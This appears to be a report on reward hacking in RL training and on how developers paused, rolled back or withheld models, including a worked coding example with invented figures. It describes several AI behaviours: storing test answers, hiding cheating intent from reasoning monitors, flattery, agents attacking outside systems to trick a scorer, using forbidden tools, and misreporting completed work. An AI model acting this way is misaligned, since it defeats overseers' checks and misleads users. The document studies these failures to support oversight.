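| *IR³* | 100 to 500 hacked examples and answers from before and after RL |
| A stronger rubric grader | Money for the grader, and a rubric that covers what matters |

Changing the environment to block an exploit is usually the best choice when possible, because the exploit then gets no reward even if no monitor detects the attempt. A penalty depends on detection and can train the policy to evade the detector. With learned reward models, there may be no such change to make, and continuing to look for new exploits is probably safer than relying on one corrected reward model.

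Any repair that slows training will look good after a fixed number of steps, because the policy has been optimised less. *Rubric Dropout* guards against this by also tracking the full training reward. A developer can also guard against it by comparing the repaired and original runs at equal proxy reward, provided that both are scored with the original reward.

### A five-block run of the coding model

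The numbers in this example are invented. The coding model trains in blocks of 50 steps and attempts 400 held-out tasks after each block. The hidden tests include the visible ones, so the difference between the two pass rates is the share of tasks on which the model's function passes all the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test.

| Block | Starts from | Visible-test reward | Hidden-test pass rate | KL from the original model | Decision |
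|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 52% | 48% | 0 nats | Begin training |
| 1 | Original model | 61% | 56% | 1.1 nats | Pass, continue |
| 2 | Block 1 | 70% | 62% | 2.3 nats | Pass, continue |
| 3 | Block 2 | 79% | 64% | 3.2 nats | Pass, continue |
| 4 | Block 3 | 91% | 55% | 4.0 nats | Fail, stop and return to block 2 |
| 5 | Block 2, with a repaired reward | 74% | 67% | 3.3 nats | Pass, continue with the repaired reward |

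After block 4, the number of tasks that pass the hidden tests has fallen from 256 to 220, with 56 tasks going from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. The drop is 4.2 paired standard errors. KL rose by less in this block than in any earlier one, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. A check on 400 fresh tasks confirms the drop, with a pass rate of 63% for the block 3 checkpoint and 54% for block 4.

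On 144 of the original tasks, the block 4 policy passes the visible tests but not all the hidden ones. The developer reads 50 of these functions and finds that 38 store the answers to the visible tests, 9 have ordinary bugs and 3 are correct but fail a hidden test for something the task never mentioned. The check therefore has a small fault, but scaled up from the sample it affects perhaps 9 of the 144 tasks, which cannot explain a drop of 36. The main fault is in the reward, because the three visible tests never change and stored answers always pass them.

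The developer then reads the corresponding functions from earlier checkpoints. After block 3, 14 of the 400 functions already stored answers, although the checkpoint passed because its hidden-test score was still rising. After block 2, only one did. The developer therefore returns to block 2 and corrects the faulty hidden test. The developer also changes the training program so that it draws new test inputs each time it scores a function and takes the expected outputs from a reference solution, which makes stored answers fail. The developer does not change λ.

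The gate after block 5 uses 400 new tasks, because the developer used the old ones to guide the repair. The block 2 checkpoint passes the hidden tests on 61% of the new tasks, and the block 5 checkpoint on 67%. The visible-test figure still uses three fixed tests per task, so it remains comparable with the earlier figures in the table. The developer reads all 28 functions that pass only those tests and finds one with stored answers, so the exploit has not spread.

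### When repairs use up the check

One could object that this repair lets the gate influence training, since the developer used the hidden tests to decide how to change the reward. The more often this happens, the more the remaining exploits will be ones that the gate cannot detect.

Suppose a run ends without an exploit 50% of the time, with an exploit that the gate detects 45% of the time, and with one that it misses 5% of the time. A developer who repairs and retrains until a run passes will accept an undetected exploit 9% of the time (5 in 55), even if each retrained run has the same odds as the first. The risk is higher if fixing the exploits that the gate detects makes the policy more likely to find ones that it misses. The new exploits of Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model suggest that this can happen.

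The objection applies most strongly when the monitor sets the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its developers gave confirmed hacks no reward, regularly audited the environments to find and fix weaknesses, and kept confirmed hacks below 2% of attempts throughout training. This is evidence that the repairs controlled the exploits the grader could detect, but the figure excludes any hacks the grader missed.

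The best response is to use a final set that has played no part in any repair. If this set has only new prompts with the same kind of hidden test, the risk in the example stays at 9%. If it also uses a different scoring method, such as having programmers read the code, and catches half of the exploits that the gate misses, the risk falls to just under 5%. A final set cannot be reused once a failure on it has guided a repair, so the number of final sets the developer can produce limits the number of release attempts. It is best to fix that number before the first attempt.

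## How developers have stopped, rolled back or withheld models

The invented coding model had hidden tests that did not have the same flaw as its reward. OpenAI had no such check for sycophancy in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days. In 2026 the company paused training more than once and withheld a finished model. Those cases are harder to interpret because they involve both faulty rewards and weak security, and outsiders have seen only part of the evidence.

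### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

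Changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage in combination. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings make up a share w of the reward, the flattering answer's advantage is

0.5w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.3.

A change that gives ratings 20% of the weight leaves flattery at a disadvantage of 0.14, so training still discourages it. A second change of the same size raises that weight to 40% and gives flattery an advantage of 0.02, so training makes it more common. A developer who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong with either.

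OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed datasets, generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The conversations were new, but the measure was largely the same as the new reward, so a policy that had learned to please users was bound to do well. The expert testers' judgement depended much less on user approval. Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

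OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

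Before this episode, OpenAI mostly used tests for harm by malicious users to decide whether to block a release, and used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It then committed to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. The commitment to block matters most, because in April OpenAI had the testers' warning but gave more weight to the ratings.

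In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. His view may be too strict, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a developer who puts user ratings into the reward can no longer treat good ratings as independent evidence of the model's quality.

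### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI again found failures during use that its tests had missed. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

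In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents were trying to do. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary, the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

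Two separate failures made the attack possible. The agents pursued the score at the expense of the task, and their environment allowed them to affect another company's systems. The controls described so far address only the first failure, and securing the environment would not have removed the policy's tendency to cheat. The agents' stated reasons are strong evidence that they were pursuing the score, but because the attack happened during an evaluation, those reasons are only indirect evidence that training had rewarded such behaviour.

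On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the pause to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. OpenAI also described work on the reward itself, including reward models that better detect unsafe behaviour and training that discourages models from exploiting graders. It took these measures partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could carry out critical cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as calling the safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

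OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new check based on the July incident. It uses the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and counts how often a model tries to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. This check is more useful than a general alignment score because it measures the shortcut directly. Its precision depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI does not report. With no attempts in 100 tests, for example, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so a good result for Astra could not show how those versions would behave.

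Anthropic, by contrast, maintained in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot that should have been off limits. Blocking access fixes the containment failure, but if an outside answer would have earned the agent more reward, further training would still favour any other way of getting one, so the developer should also examine the reward. By 23 October OpenAI had described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences.

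### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI treated its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as separate from the September pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

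This case is the closest to the gates described earlier. OpenAI compared a candidate with the last accepted model, found a decline in behaviour that it considered serious, and withheld the candidate. Less than a month before, it had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, so a good result for one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next in the series. Outsiders would need to know the size of each decline and the number of tests to judge how much of the decline could be noise.

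A faulty reward could have caused both problems. A grader that accepts a model's claim to have finished a task will reward false claims, and a reward for finishing tasks gives a model no reason to stop and ask for permission. This explanation is plausible, but other changes in training could have had the same effect. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for new RL runs. Wolf and colleagues' results support restarting from the base model, but if the reward caused the problems, OpenAI also has to change it before the new runs.

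OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company held the model back. It also describes a more general requirement that models pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before public release. The review considers the model and its safeguards together.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that OpenAI cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies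 the idea earlier, to a model still in training, and its guidelines do not cover deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute also argues, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge during development, but it wants to help establish good practice, not mandate requirements.

The following table combines the main guidelines from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* with those that thezvi lists:

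| What the developer documents | What it should establish |
|---|---|
| Automated and manual review of training tasks, tuning of graders, analysis of earlier runs | Training will not reward exploits |
| Alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, thresholds that block the run | The current policy behaves well enough to continue |
| How often the model recognises that it is being tested | Good test results are likely to hold in real use |
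| Isolation of the training environment, attempts to break it | A misbehaving agent can do little harm |
| Live monitoring, automatic pauses, a way to roll back | Staff can stop a bad run in time |
| Written dissent, approval by the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Someone has argued against the run, and named people are responsible for it |

The first three rows cover what the model has learned, and the next two cover what it could do if that learning went wrong. A run needs both kinds of evidence, and developers shouldn't accept a grader that rewards exploits just because the model is well isolated.

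Recent results suggest that evaluations have a serious weakness, which is that models can often recognise them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a November study by OpenAI of six of its models. The models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, compared with 5% to 24% of the sessions analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could easily pass an evaluation. Models may also recognise tests without writing it down, so the true rates are probably higher.

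The proposal also has critics. thezvi thinks an attempted violation should count as an incident even when safeguards stop it, in line with the earlier advice to count failed attempts at hacking. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related scheme in which outside auditors judge safety cases before deployment. He argues that checks on deployment alone may come too late, and that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve models on weak grounds. OpenAI's version partly avoids the timing problem because it applies during training. It still lacks a known method for making a compelling case, and approval by the company's own executives gives less protection against commercial pressure than outside auditors would.

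### Why graders do not see the chain of thought

OpenAI's guidelines would stop automated graders from reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often wrote openly about their plans to cheat. When researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

This follows from how the reward is calculated. If an exploit earns 1 and a grader subtracts 1 when the reasoning mentions it, an exploit with open reasoning earns 0, while the same exploit with innocent-looking reasoning still earns 1. If 5% of exploits start out concealed, the formula for the optimal policy at λ = 0.2 multiplies the odds of concealment by e⁵ ≈ 148, so about 89% of exploits end up concealed. The penalty on the reasoning still leaves a concealed exploit more rewarding than an honest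 failure.

If graders see only the model's actions and results, they can still penalise exploits they detect there, and monitors can use the reasoning as a held-out check. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning during training and alert staff, who can pause a run. A little training pressure can still reach the reasoning if staff change the reward in response to what the monitors find. Errors in the training program can also expose the reasoning to graders, as in the accidental grading that Redwood Research reviewed.

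Access to a model's reasoning doesn't always make a monitor better. In a security simulation that Exame describes, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the withheld one, to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other studies have found that the reasoning helps, so developers should test each monitor with and without it before relying on either version.

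### What outsiders cannot verify

Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 agent transcripts. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the related behaviour that OpenAI has described in training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its planned repairs. The investigators also did not check the company's own report. Their finding about motives therefore can't establish whether the reward caused the behaviour or whether the August changes corrected it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to answer such questions.

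Reviewers with more access have faced other limits. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring, and they found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. They published only a broad summary of a 61-page report, and OpenAI had the right to redact it.

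On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will use training data, checkpoints and records of changes to training to test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. Unlike the July investigation, this test bears directly on the reward. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also decline to confirm what employees say, and Apollo must then establish the point independently or leave it out. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

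Outsiders also have no common measure for comparing the developers' decisions. OpenAI has presented its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories met similar standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks but said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. In late November OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses each one. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains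 from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL produces many of those gains, so a limit on perplexity alone would do little to restrict how strongly a developer optimises a model against its reward.
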